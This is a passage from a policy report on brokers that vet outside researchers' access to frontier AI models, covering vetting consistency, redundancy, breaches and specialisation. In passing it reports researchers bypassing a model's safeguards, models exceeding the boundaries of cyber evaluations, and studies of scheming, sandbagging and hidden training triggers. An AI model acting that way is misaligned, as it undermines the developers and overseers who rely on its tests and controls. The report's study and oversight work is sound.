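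The shortage has eased since then. Notified bodies had issued 18,010 certificates under the regulation by February 2026, up from 12,177 a year earlier. They had received 32,898 applications, but nearly 10,000 of these were for changes to existing certificates, so the gap between applications and certificates isn't simply a backlog. Certification is still slow, and 92 per cent of the notified bodies that had certified both a product and its maker's quality system usually needed more than a year after signing the contract.

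Notified bodies cause less than half of this delay, because manufacturers account for 58 per cent of the time, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. Only 14 of the 52 bodies report that more than half of the files they receive are complete. Lack of staff makes up just 6 per cent of the reasons that notified bodies gave for refusing applications. Even so, more than half of EU device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the rules, according to a study for the Commission cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*.

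The EU thus has good figures on how many certificates notified bodies issue, how long they take and why they refuse applications, but not on whether two notified bodies would reach the same decision on the same hip implant. Nobody seems to have repeated the journalists' test on the bodies that remained after the inspections. The stricter system caused years of scarce capacity, and the EU still can't say how much more consistent it made decisions.

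### Checking consistency in a federation

An accreditor has five main tools for keeping brokers' decisions consistent. They differ most in which mistakes they can detect and how much time they take away from reviewing real applications.

Of the ways to make vetting more consistent, publishing criteria takes the fewest resources. Criteria help when committees disagree about a question that nobody has answered, such as whether parents may opt out instead of signing a form. Gale and colleagues asked for guidance on that point. But England's committees still disagreed even though they already had guidance, training and a common form. With frontier models, reviewers would soon see projects that nobody had thought of when writing the access criteria. An accreditor could publish worked examples along with the rules, such as a redacted version of Ruiz's 2,000 questions showing which 140 the reviewers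 removed and the reason for each.

Test applications measure brokers' decisions directly. Suppose the accreditor sent each broker 20 fake applications from malicious researchers. A careless broker that approved 10 per cent of malicious applicants would make at least one mistake in 88 per cent of these tests. But a good broker that approved only 2 per cent would also make at least one mistake in about a third of the tests, so a single mistake should lead to a closer look, not removal. With three brokers, the 60 fake applications would increase the number of reviews in the previous section's example by about 5 per cent.

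Convincing fake applications are hard to make, because a broker would call the applicant's university and read her papers. The accreditor would need universities willing to vouch for people who don't exist. England's method of sending out old applications avoids this problem, but reviewers know they are being watched. The method also takes little time, since a committee considers about six studies at its monthly meeting and three tests a year take up about 4 per cent of its time.

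In a joint inspection, the accreditor examines a broker's staff, security and procedures with experts from other countries or other brokers. Joint inspections suit an international federation, where each national accreditor might favour its own brokers. The European experience suggests that they can remove weak members, but inspectors look at how a broker works and may never learn how it would decide a given case. The accreditor could limit the loss of capacity by inspecting brokers in turn and letting existing ones keep operating in the meantime, though a bad broker would then operate for longer. A rule requiring the accreditor to withdraw accreditation, like the FRONTIER Act's rule for assessors, would make that delay harder to justify.

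In sampling, the accreditor takes finished files from each broker and has new reviewers decide them again without knowing the outcome. The sample includes approvals as well as refusals, and applicants can't tell which files the accreditor will pick. Sampling is harder with small brokers, because the accreditor would need about 80 comparable files from each broker to tell one that wrongly refuses 20 per cent of genuine applicants from one that wrongly refuses 40 per cent. With fewer files, it would have to read the reasons instead of counting verdicts, so brokers would have to record which criterion decided each case. The English minutes often listed a concern under the wrong heading or only in the final decision.

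An appeals body can make brokers' decisions more consistent by publishing its rulings for later applicants and reviewers to follow. But only refused applicants will appeal, so appeals never reveal that a broker is too lenient. The accreditor could let developers challenge approvals on narrow security grounds, though this might give them back some of their control. No study seems to measure how appeals affect consistency. The appeals body's workload depends on how many refused applicants appeal, and if all of them did, it would have as many reviews to do as a second broker.

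### When variation reflects local knowledge

Brokers ought to differ on some decisions, because a broker in Barcelona knows things about Ruiz and her laboratory that one in Paris doesn't. WCG's *FDA's Proposed Rule for Single IRB Review in Cooperative Research* (2025) lists four exceptions to the FDA's proposed single-board rule, including unusual legal requirements and highly specialised products that need local expertise. The Veterans Affairs waivers also rested on a local fact, the state of a university's computer systems.

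Local knowledge can't explain most of the variation in the ethics tests, though. The British committees all read the same file about a nationwide trial, and they split over a principle. An accreditor could check whether local knowledge explains an unusual decision by asking the broker to name the local fact behind it. If Barcelona hesitates because it knows that Ruiz's laboratory lost confidential data last year, it can put that fact in her file, and Paris would then hesitate too. If the Paris reviewers simply dislike questions about software vulnerabilities, they have no local fact to name.

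People involved in research ethics review seem to want local input without separate local decisions. *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, a survey, found that only 21 per cent of researchers and 31 per cent of committee members wanted to keep separate reviews at every site. Regional or national committees had the support of 22 per cent of researchers and 16 per cent of committee members. Researchers most often preferred one designated committee, while committee members most often preferred a joint review.

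The World Health Organization's ethics committee reached a similar view after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Many of the trials needed approval from several committees, some of which disagreed, and attempts to merge the reviews mostly failed. *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies* recommends a joint committee with members from every country and institution involved, to bring their different perspectives to a single decision. A joint committee takes more people's time per case, so it suits a few risky or unusual applications better than routine ones.

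Other disagreements come from values, and more information wouldn't settle them. Trace and Kolstoe think that some inconsistency among ethics committees is probably inevitable, and that nobody has worked out how much is acceptable. For access to frontier models, the acceptable amount may depend on what is being judged. Specialists should be able to agree on technical questions, such as whether a set of prompts would help someone write a working attack, so an accreditor could reasonably insist on one answer. The accreditor could let brokers differ on matters of scientific taste, such as whether Ruiz's probe is a promising idea.

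## Redundancy and common points of failure

A budget cut, a break-in or a government order can shut down even a broker that decides accurately and consistently. In a federation, other brokers can take over unless the same cause has shut them down too.

### How duplication makes a system reliable

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplicated public agencies in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He was responding to reformers who wanted to remove overlap between agencies because it looked like waste. Landau argued that engineers deliberately duplicate critical parts, and that this can make a system more reliable than any of its parts. This works only if the parts fail independently, so that a fault that stops one doesn't stop the others.

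If each broker is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, a country with one broker has no access for about 36 days a year. With three independent brokers, all three are unavailable at once only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or about nine hours a year. But if all three depend on one developer's interface, and it fails 5 per cent of the time, researchers lose access during those failures however many brokers are open.

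| Brokers | No access, if brokers fail independently | No access, if they also share a part that fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | Almost never | 5.0% |

The second and third brokers are still worth having, but adding more cannot bring the gap below 5 per cent. A country with three brokers would do better to make the shared part more reliable than to add a fourth.

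The table counts access as available if any broker is open, which is generous. If three brokers each handle a third of the applications and have no spare staff, average capacity is 90 per cent, the same as for a single broker, although closures are partial rather than complete. If only one of the three has reviewers who understand activations, Marta Ruiz has no backup when that broker is closed.

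Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models agencies that care about the result but would rather not do the work. If each expects another to step in, all of them may do less, so several agencies can be less likely to finish a job than one would be. Access brokers might respond this way to awkward applications, each referring the applicant to another broker.

Separate offices can also fail from a shared cause. The four American statistical agencies that cut back access in 2025, for example, all drew on the same federal workforce.

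### The June directive

Two events in 2026 show how access to frontier models can fail. No access broker exists for these models, but both events would have affected brokers.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). The order was an export control directive, which normally restricts the sale of sensitive technology abroad. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). A member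 of the House of Lords said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive.

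If Ruiz had been studying Fable 5 then, she would have lost 12 of her 40 working days. Brokers in Barcelona, Paris and Berlin would all have lost access to the model at the same time, so the number of brokers in Europe would have made no difference to her.

Vetting might have let some researchers keep their access. The directive didn't cover American citizens, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. A broker that had checked its researchers' passports could have told the company which accounts to leave on. This requires good records and a way to switch off accounts individually, which a single broker could have as easily as a federation.

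One protection is for a broker to work with more than one developer. Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available, so a broker with several suppliers could have offered Ruiz another model. Another company's closed model might have answered her question, but a researcher halfway through a study of Fable 5 itself could not have switched.

For the newest models, though, a second developer was a poor backup, because the same government could restrict access to both companies' models despite their separate contracts and servers. On 25 June, while the controls were still in force, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. The report relies on one anonymous source. The disputed CNBC reporting on Gold Eagle suggests the same problem,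 since it covers both companies' partner lists, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

### Britain's exclusion in September

Britain's AI Security Institute tested both of Anthropic's June models before release, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did get access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that, by Anthropic's account, no organisation outside the United States had the model.

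At that point a second developer still helped, because the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. That changed within weeks, and on 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold back new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the reason was "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

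The institute's earlier access seems to contradict what the official said, unless American agencies had gone first each time. It is also unclear whether the policy explains the missing Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain regained access after 17 days. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He had reportedly lobbied for the reversal, and he credited a summit with King Charles with helping to bring it about. A university consortium running an access broker could not have enlisted the King's help. The institute could not have gone to court, because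 it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The institute's access continued for some time, and by December it had published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

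### Which federations would have survived

The two events would have treated the same federation differently, depending on where its brokers were and whose models they offered.

| Federation | June directive | September request |
|---|---|---|
| American brokers, Anthropic's models only | Loses both new models; American citizens might keep them if the brokers can prove nationality | Probably unaffected |
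| American brokers, several developers | Keeps other companies' released models; GPT-5.6 limited to approved partners | Probably unaffected |
| European brokers, Anthropic's models only | Loses both new models | Loses early access to new models |
| European brokers, several American developers | Keeps other companies' released models | Keeps early access to GPT-6 Astra; loses it for later models |
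| Brokers anywhere that host open-weight models | Keeps those models | Keeps those models |

Only the last row is unaffected by both events. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it, whatever its developer or the developer's government later decides. A broker that kept several strong open models in its enclave would give researchers something to work on during an outage, though the closed models they applied to study would still be unavailable.

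An American federation would have fared best in September, but that doesn't make it safe. All the major American developers give early access to their models to CAISI, which has no permanent legal basis. Its director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his links to Anthropic, his former employer (Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). If CAISI were the only access broker, a dispute between the White House and one company could disrupt research on every company's models. Several independent American brokers would protect against that, unless the government also turned against them.

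Legal limits on the government would help against both events. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. If such a law cut the shared part's failure time from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, three brokers would leave a gap of 2.1 per cent instead of 5.1 per cent. RUSI also sees a political benefit in common standards. Without them, each developer negotiates with the government alone, and a company out of favour with the government has little leverage. An agreed standard could give developers more standing to resist government pressure, though it would not remove it.

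### One world clearinghouse or national brokers

An international clearinghouse would depend on the country that hosts it. The host controls who can enter, which staff can work there and whether the buildings have electricity. A treaty can limit that control without removing it. In 1988 the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa to address the United Nations in New York, despite its headquarters agreement with the UN, and the General Assembly moved the session to Geneva.

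Putting the clearinghouse in a neutral country would protect its files and its decisions about individual researchers from American pressure. But as long as the strongest closed models come from American companies, the clearinghouse would depend on both the host government and the American government. If each independently blocked access 5 per cent of the time, the clearinghouse would be without models almost 10 per cent of the time. A clearinghouse in Washington would depend on only one government, but that government would have far more control over it.

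If one national broker closes, the others can keep running. If the Spanish broker lost its budget, the Paris one would still be open, but Ruiz could use it only if France accepted foreign applicants. For national brokers to back each other up, their countries therefore need mutual recognition. Ten countries would need 45 agreements to arrange this in pairs, or one agreement that all ten signed. Developers and the American government would also have to accept the arrangement, since the government can tell developers not to serve foreigners.

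A state can also withdraw recognition for reasons unrelated to the quality of the vetting. In May 2021 Switzerland ended talks on a broader treaty with the European Union. The EU stopped applying their mutual recognition agreement to new medical devices the same day, although the work of Swiss certifiers had not got worse.

No country seems to have agreed to recognise another's vetting of AI researchers. The nearest thing is an April 2024 agreement between AISI, the British institute, and its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI. That agreement didn't prevent the exclusion two years later. An agreement on researchers would probably be at least as fragile, because governments care less about researchers than about their own testers.

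### More sites, more break-ins

The argument for redundancy treats every additional broker as a backup. To a security officer, each one is another place to rob.

If each broker has a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in any year, the chance that at least one of ten independent brokers has a breach that year is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 per cent. Over ten years, the chance rises to 63 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for a single broker.

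The harm from a breach depends on what each broker holds. If each holds a tenth of the sensitive material, such as the logs and saved activations of its own researchers, a breach exposes a tenth. The expected loss is 10 × 1 per cent × one tenth, or 1 per cent of the material a year, the same as for a single broker that holds everything. The federation has more frequent but smaller breaches, and it will almost certainly never lose everything at once.

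If each of the ten brokers holds everything, such as a full copy of a model's weights, a breach at any one of them is a total loss. The risk of losing everything in a given year is then 9.6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single broker. To match the single broker, each of the ten would have to cut its risk to about 0.1 per cent.

Some kinds of access can't be split among brokers so that each holds only a part. A stolen key to a helpful-only model gives the thief all of the model's abilities for as long as the key works, even if the broker that lost it served only five researchers. The broker can cancel a stolen key but can't recall stolen activations, though a small set of activations reveals much less than a large one. So an accreditor could reasonably let many brokers store their own researchers' data and allow very few, or none, to hold weights. The American research data centres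 do something similar, with 37 rooms connected to one set of servers.

The ten brokers would also differ in security. Suppose nine each have a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of a breach, and the tenth, a small institute with an old computer system, has a 10 per cent risk. The chance of at least one breach in a year is then 14 per cent, and it falls to 4.4 per cent if the accreditor removes the tenth. In this example, finding and removing the weakest broker reduces the risk much more than improving the other nine would.

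If all ten brokers ran the same enclave software, an attacker could use a single flaw to break into all of them and get everything, even though each broker held only a tenth. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argues that extra guards at nuclear sites can share a hidden weakness or leave the work to each other, and that any of them might be an insider who helps thieves. An additional broker likewise brings more staff whom an attacker could bribe.

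For stored files, it is possible to get some protection against both closures and theft. An encryption key can have three parts held by different brokers, with any two parts enough to open the files. If each broker is unavailable 10 per cent of the time and has a 1 per cent yearly risk of a breach, independently of the others, the results are:

| Who can open the files | Files unavailable | Yearly chance that a thief can open them |
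|---|---|---|
| One broker | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Any two of three together | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Only all three together | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three brokers to open a file is better than relying on a single broker on both counts, but it involves a second broker every time a researcher opens a file. It would not have helped in June, when the researchers would still have had their files but not the model.

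## Specialisation and economies of scale

Supporters of specialised brokers want each one to work in a field it knows well. A federation that specialises this way gives up some of its backup, because brokers can stand in for each other only if they can do the same work. It also has to pay for several sets of staff. Specialisation can still be worthwhile if specialists make much better decisions.

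### What a reviewer has to know

Suppose a biologist wants to test whether a model that doesn't refuse requests could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. She only needs to send questions and read the answers. The danger lies in the answers, so her reviewer must be able to tell which would teach an attacker something he couldn't find in a textbook.

When a security researcher lets a model attack a practice network, the model may get out and attack real computers, so his reviewer has to judge whether the network is properly closed off. Marta Ruiz, who wants to read activations, could mostly harm the developer, by leaking details of the model's design. A sociologist who studies how chatbots affect lonely teenagers may need real conversations, so her reviewer should understand privacy and research on children.

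A broker staffed by security experts might question Ruiz for weeks about her software prompts, then approve the sociologist without noticing that the transcripts contain names and addresses.

Developers already divide some of their vetting by field. Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists, and Lavinda records that access under it lasts a year, or about half a year for high-risk use. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives vetted security researchers more permissive models. OpenAI also divided outside testing of GPT-5 by subject, with separate assessments of long autonomous tasks, scheming, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work.

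Even a specialist can run an unsafe test. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations run by two outside testers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to an earlier story that attributes incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by Irregular, a testing firm that specialises in cybersecurity. If the story is right, a specialist that serves several developers can repeat the same mistake with each of them.

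Specialists also tend to know each other. In a small field like interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, the best-qualified reviewer of Ruiz's probe may be a friend or a competitor. A general broker can more easily find a neutral reviewer, but that reviewer may not understand the proposal.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

RUSI has made the most detailed attempt to match risks to kinds of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts, some from frontier developers, and three online workshops held in late 2025. Google supported the project. The paper's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to harms such as model theft or tampering.

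A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table below applies the ratings to five hypothetical projects.

| Project | Access needed | Rated high | Rated medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a released model reveal steps of a dangerous experiment? | Queries | Getting round safeguards | Theft by copying answers, use as a weapon, stolen passwords, access that outlasts the project |
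| Can a model with tools break into a practice network? | Tools and outside connections | Access that outlasts the project | Getting round safeguards |
| Does Ruiz's probe detect deliberate underperformance? | Reading the model's internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstructing the model, getting round safeguards, use as a weapon, stolen passwords |
| Can extra training plant a hidden trigger? | Changing the model's internals | Tampering, getting round safeguards, use as a weapon, access that outlasts the project | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen passwords |
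| Did the model see the test questions in training? | Training data | Reconstructing the model, accidental exposure | Tampering, use as a weapon, stolen passwords |

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest access overall, and queries and evaluation data as the least risky. They call these ratings indicative and open to change. The experts had little data on incidents involving outside evaluators, so many ratings rest on laboratory research and on security failures elsewhere.

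One of those failures did involve researchers. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outsiders, and the complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had vetted the recipients but let them keep copies of the files, which an enclave would have prevented.

The matrix also puts activations in the same row as weights, so Ruiz's request gets the same "high" for theft as a request to read the whole model. But activations from six layers are far from a working copy. An interpretability specialist would see this at once, whereas a generalist following the matrix might wrongly refuse Ruiz.

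The ratings don't depend on the subject, either. A question about viruses and one about tax law both count as queries, and helpful-only models have no row. The matrix also leaves out users' conversations, so it would help little with the sociologist's request. A broker could use it to set security rules, but would still need a biologist to read the virus questions.

Much of the security work is the same in every field. Hurel and colleagues found that stolen passwords and access that was never revoked make every other risk worse. They recommend hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically and checks for dormant accounts. Brokers for biology and social science would both need these measures, which is an argument for buying them once.

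### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements that divided a set of outside assessments among Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These are assessors that OpenAI chose, not access brokers, but the agreements are still the best recent example of how a developer splits up sensitive work.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Who reads the results |
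|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, approved staff | The public, in two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts, monitoring records | The public, after redactions |
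| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | The public, for released models only; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets everything |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

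The split partly follows expertise. Apollo Research is known for work on scheming, and Goodfire for interpretability. But all four work on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and on the safeguards against failures. None of the agreements covers biology, cyberattacks or effects on society. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

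If a developer draws the boundaries between specialist brokers, it can leave out topics it doesn't want examined. An accreditor could draw them instead, but some projects would still cross those boundaries. Ruiz, for example, needs someone who understands activations and someone who can judge 2,000 questions about software vulnerabilities. With one broker for interpretability and another for security, she might need both to approve her project, and either could wrongly refuse her.

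#### Terms that differ from one assessor to the next

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the agreements. Transluce staff were to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. OpenAI approves each staff member, decides on any request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce controls the rest of its report, will publish which requests OpenAI declined and can take disputes to the board committee. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

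Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publicly explain how the conditions limited its work, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. METR's scope is narrower than the survey of misalignment it proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

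Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support this objection. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that nobody can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that standards for such assessments don't exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

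### What a large broker does better

#### Bargaining

These agreements support the claim that one body would get better terms. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI recently fired, says he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. He has a grievance against the company, but the published terms fit his account. Four organisations negotiated separately and got four different sets of terms. A body that negotiated for all of them could have asked for Apollo's right to explain limits and Transluce's route to the board, and refused to send anybody until every assessor had both.

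That threat works only if the developer wants the researchers. OpenAI gains credibility from outside assessors, and it presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that it and other companies signed in September. It gains much less from a postdoc's study of activations, so if a single broker threatened to withdraw its researchers, a developer might let them go.

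A single broker that gets a third of its projects from one company also has a reason to avoid disputes with it. Several negotiators can learn from each other if they publish their terms. The next assessor to negotiate with OpenAI knows what to ask for because Apollo Research and Transluce disclosed the terms they got.

#### Staff

Assessments use a lot of scarce staff time. Apollo's team of six for four months is 24 person-months of work at one developer. At an assumed cost of $300,000 per person per year, that is $600,000. METR, with $71 million in commitments, can spare six people for Anthropic, but few organisations have resources like that. When three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack on site at OpenAI, they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than that of human researchers.

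Reviewing an application takes far less time than an assessment, but the same people do both. A specialist who needs two days for a review can do about 110 in a year of 220 working days. A field with 20 applications a year would take her 40 days. A small broker specialising in that field would either pay her for idle time or share her with another employer.

Sharing reviewers also shortens the queue. Suppose four reviewers are each busy 80 per cent of the time, applications arrive at random, and reviews take two working days on average but vary widely in length. If each reviewer handles a separate field, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of eight working days for a review to start. If the same four can each take any application, the wait falls to about a day and a half.

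One large broker saves time on work that any trained employee can do, such as identity checks and routine projects. The saving disappears when only a biologist can judge biology applications, because four specialists in one office have four queues, just as they would in four offices. In Britain, the secretariat of the statistics panel approves 55 per cent of projects without the panel's members. If brokers for AI models could settle the same share without a specialist, one specialist could cover a field with more than 200 applications a year.

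#### Facilities

An enclave costs money before any researcher uses it. Findata's €3.6 million a year comes to very roughly €30,000 for each new permit, although the money also covers amendments, data preparation and the enclave. An enclave for frontier AI research could cost much more, because the developer's secrets inside it would attract better-equipped thieves and the research would need more computing power.

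In its pilot, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI but avoids most of these costs because OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace. A broker could use developers' facilities in the same way, but the developer could then watch researchers at work and end their access.

### Universities as brokers

A country that didn't want to build new brokers could accredit its universities. Universities already employ many of the applicants and have ethics boards and IT security staff. But each university specialises in knowing its own people, whatever their subject, and may have nobody who can judge a request for a model's activations.

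Lavinda's study of AI awards to academics tests whether universities are ready for even the simpler version of the job. She uses the term "authorization gap" for the distance between receiving AI access and having the institution's authorisation to use it as intended. On 19 September 2026 she saved the public terms of 15 access programmes, most of them American. She excluded two that offered general cloud credits without mentioning AI and three whose deadlines had passed, leaving ten.

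She listed ten things to record for each programme, tried the list on three of them, revised it once and then made no further changes. Two AI-assisted passes each coded all ten programmes from the saved pages, without access to the other's answers. The passes disagreed on some points, so she reports both results.

Lavinda had expected to find many hidden conditions that only an institution could meet. Both passes found just three in the whole sample. The gaps came after the award:

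- Six programmes didn't state how long access would last.
- Seven published nothing about whether recipients used their access or what came of it.
- Between five and seven left it unclear who would be responsible for the use and for people the recipient added.

The two passes matched exactly on how long access lasted, so that finding is solid. They agreed on whether a recipient could start work without her institution's help for only five of the ten programmes. Cohen's kappa for this question was 0.275, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Two AI-assisted passes may share a misreading, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people.

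Her request to her own university was about as easy as such requests get. It covered supervised students working with published papers and public data, and excluded confidential records. The university had not replied when she published the paper, though she does not claim that anyone there acted improperly.

The university had a detailed policy but no visible way to get a decision under it. Lavinda expects universities with existing contracts and security reviews to use awards routinely, while the first applicant elsewhere has to work out how to use the award as it runs out. If universities became brokers, the gap between rich and poor ones would probably widen, because the rich ones would also decide on deeper access. Universities can document the process, as the University of Maryland's engineering school does by publishing the ways to get Claude, including those for which it offers no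 central support.

Lavinda proposes that programmes report how many awards lead to any real use, how long that takes and whether the work is still going after, say, 90 days. An accreditor could require the same figures from every broker. They would have shown the delay faced by the American tax researchers who had approval in 2024 and still couldn't start in 2025.

### How many applications justify a specialised broker

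Suppose, as an invented but plausible example, that a general broker wrongly refuses 20 per cent of genuine applicants, a specialised one refuses only 10 per cent, and 99 per cent of applicants are genuine. If each lost project is valued at $100,000, as in the earlier section on wrong approvals, the specialised broker is worth $9,900 more per application than the general one. If running a separate broker with its own enclave costs $4 million a year, excluding reviews, which is close to Findata's total spending, a field needs about 400 applications a year to justify one.

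| Assumptions | Yearly cost of the extra broker | Applications needed in that field |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals fall from 20% to 10% | $4 million | 404 |
| The same, and wrong approvals also fall from 2% to 1%, at $49 million each | $4 million | 270 |
| Wrong refusals fall only from 20% to 15% | $4 million | 808 |
| Wrong refusals fall to 10%, but the enclave is expensive | $20 million | 2,020 |
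| Wrong refusals fall to 10%, and the broker shares an existing enclave | $0.5 million | 51 |

Comparable systems receive few applications, even across all fields. Sixteen American agencies received 317 applications through their joint website in 2025, and Europe's regulators received 49 requests for platform data in nearly seven months. If demand for deep access to frontier models were similar, no single country would have enough applicants for a separate broker and enclave in each field, but a country could well afford specialised reviewers who share an enclave.

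Demand could be much larger. According to Lavinda, Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for verified scientific groups. But those seats are for the ordinary product, and most scientists who use Claude to write code will never ask for its activations. Nobody can know how many would ask until a broker offers access to activations.

The fall in wrong refusals is also a guess. The tests on ethics boards sent the same study to many general committees, so they can't show whether specialists would refuse fewer good projects. If specialists were no better than generalists, a separate broker would not pay for itself on these terms, however many people applied.

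## Combined designs and the differences between data and models

Most of the evidence about access brokers comes from networks that share confidential records. A frontier model differs from a set of records in four ways that matter to a broker. A private company owns it, people can do harm by using it, it usually stays on the company's servers, and a better model soon replaces it.

### A private developer can refuse or withdraw

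Public bodies can also turn researchers away, and several American statistical agencies stopped taking applications in 2025. But under the US Standard Application Process, those agencies must follow shared criteria and hear appeals, which AI developers have no duty to do.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to limit, suspend or end a user's access if it suspects a violation. Under the rules of its AI for Science programme, which gives researchers free credits, Anthropic makes the final decision on applications and can disqualify one at its sole discretion over any concern about compliance with the rules. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service, but only to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company.

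Britain's system for government records shows that central vetting can work even when data owners can refuse access. The UK Statistics Authority applies one standard to people and projects, but the department that holds the data must still consent. A broker for AI models could start the same way, without any new law, but its appeal panel could then overturn only the broker's own refusals.

A contract could limit the developer's power to withdraw access. For example, the developer could suspend an account immediately in an emergency, but would have to give the broker its reasons within two working days and restore access if an independent panel found no violation. The contract would have to take precedence over the developer's general terms, which allow suspension on suspicion alone. A developer could still refuse to sign unless it had a legal duty to provide access, like the one in the EU's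 Digital Services Act.

### Harm can come from using the model

Confidential records mostly cause harm when identifying information leaves the secure room, so data centres check results before releasing them. A model's answer can cause harm as soon as the wrong person reads it, because that person can remember the steps it describes without exporting a file.

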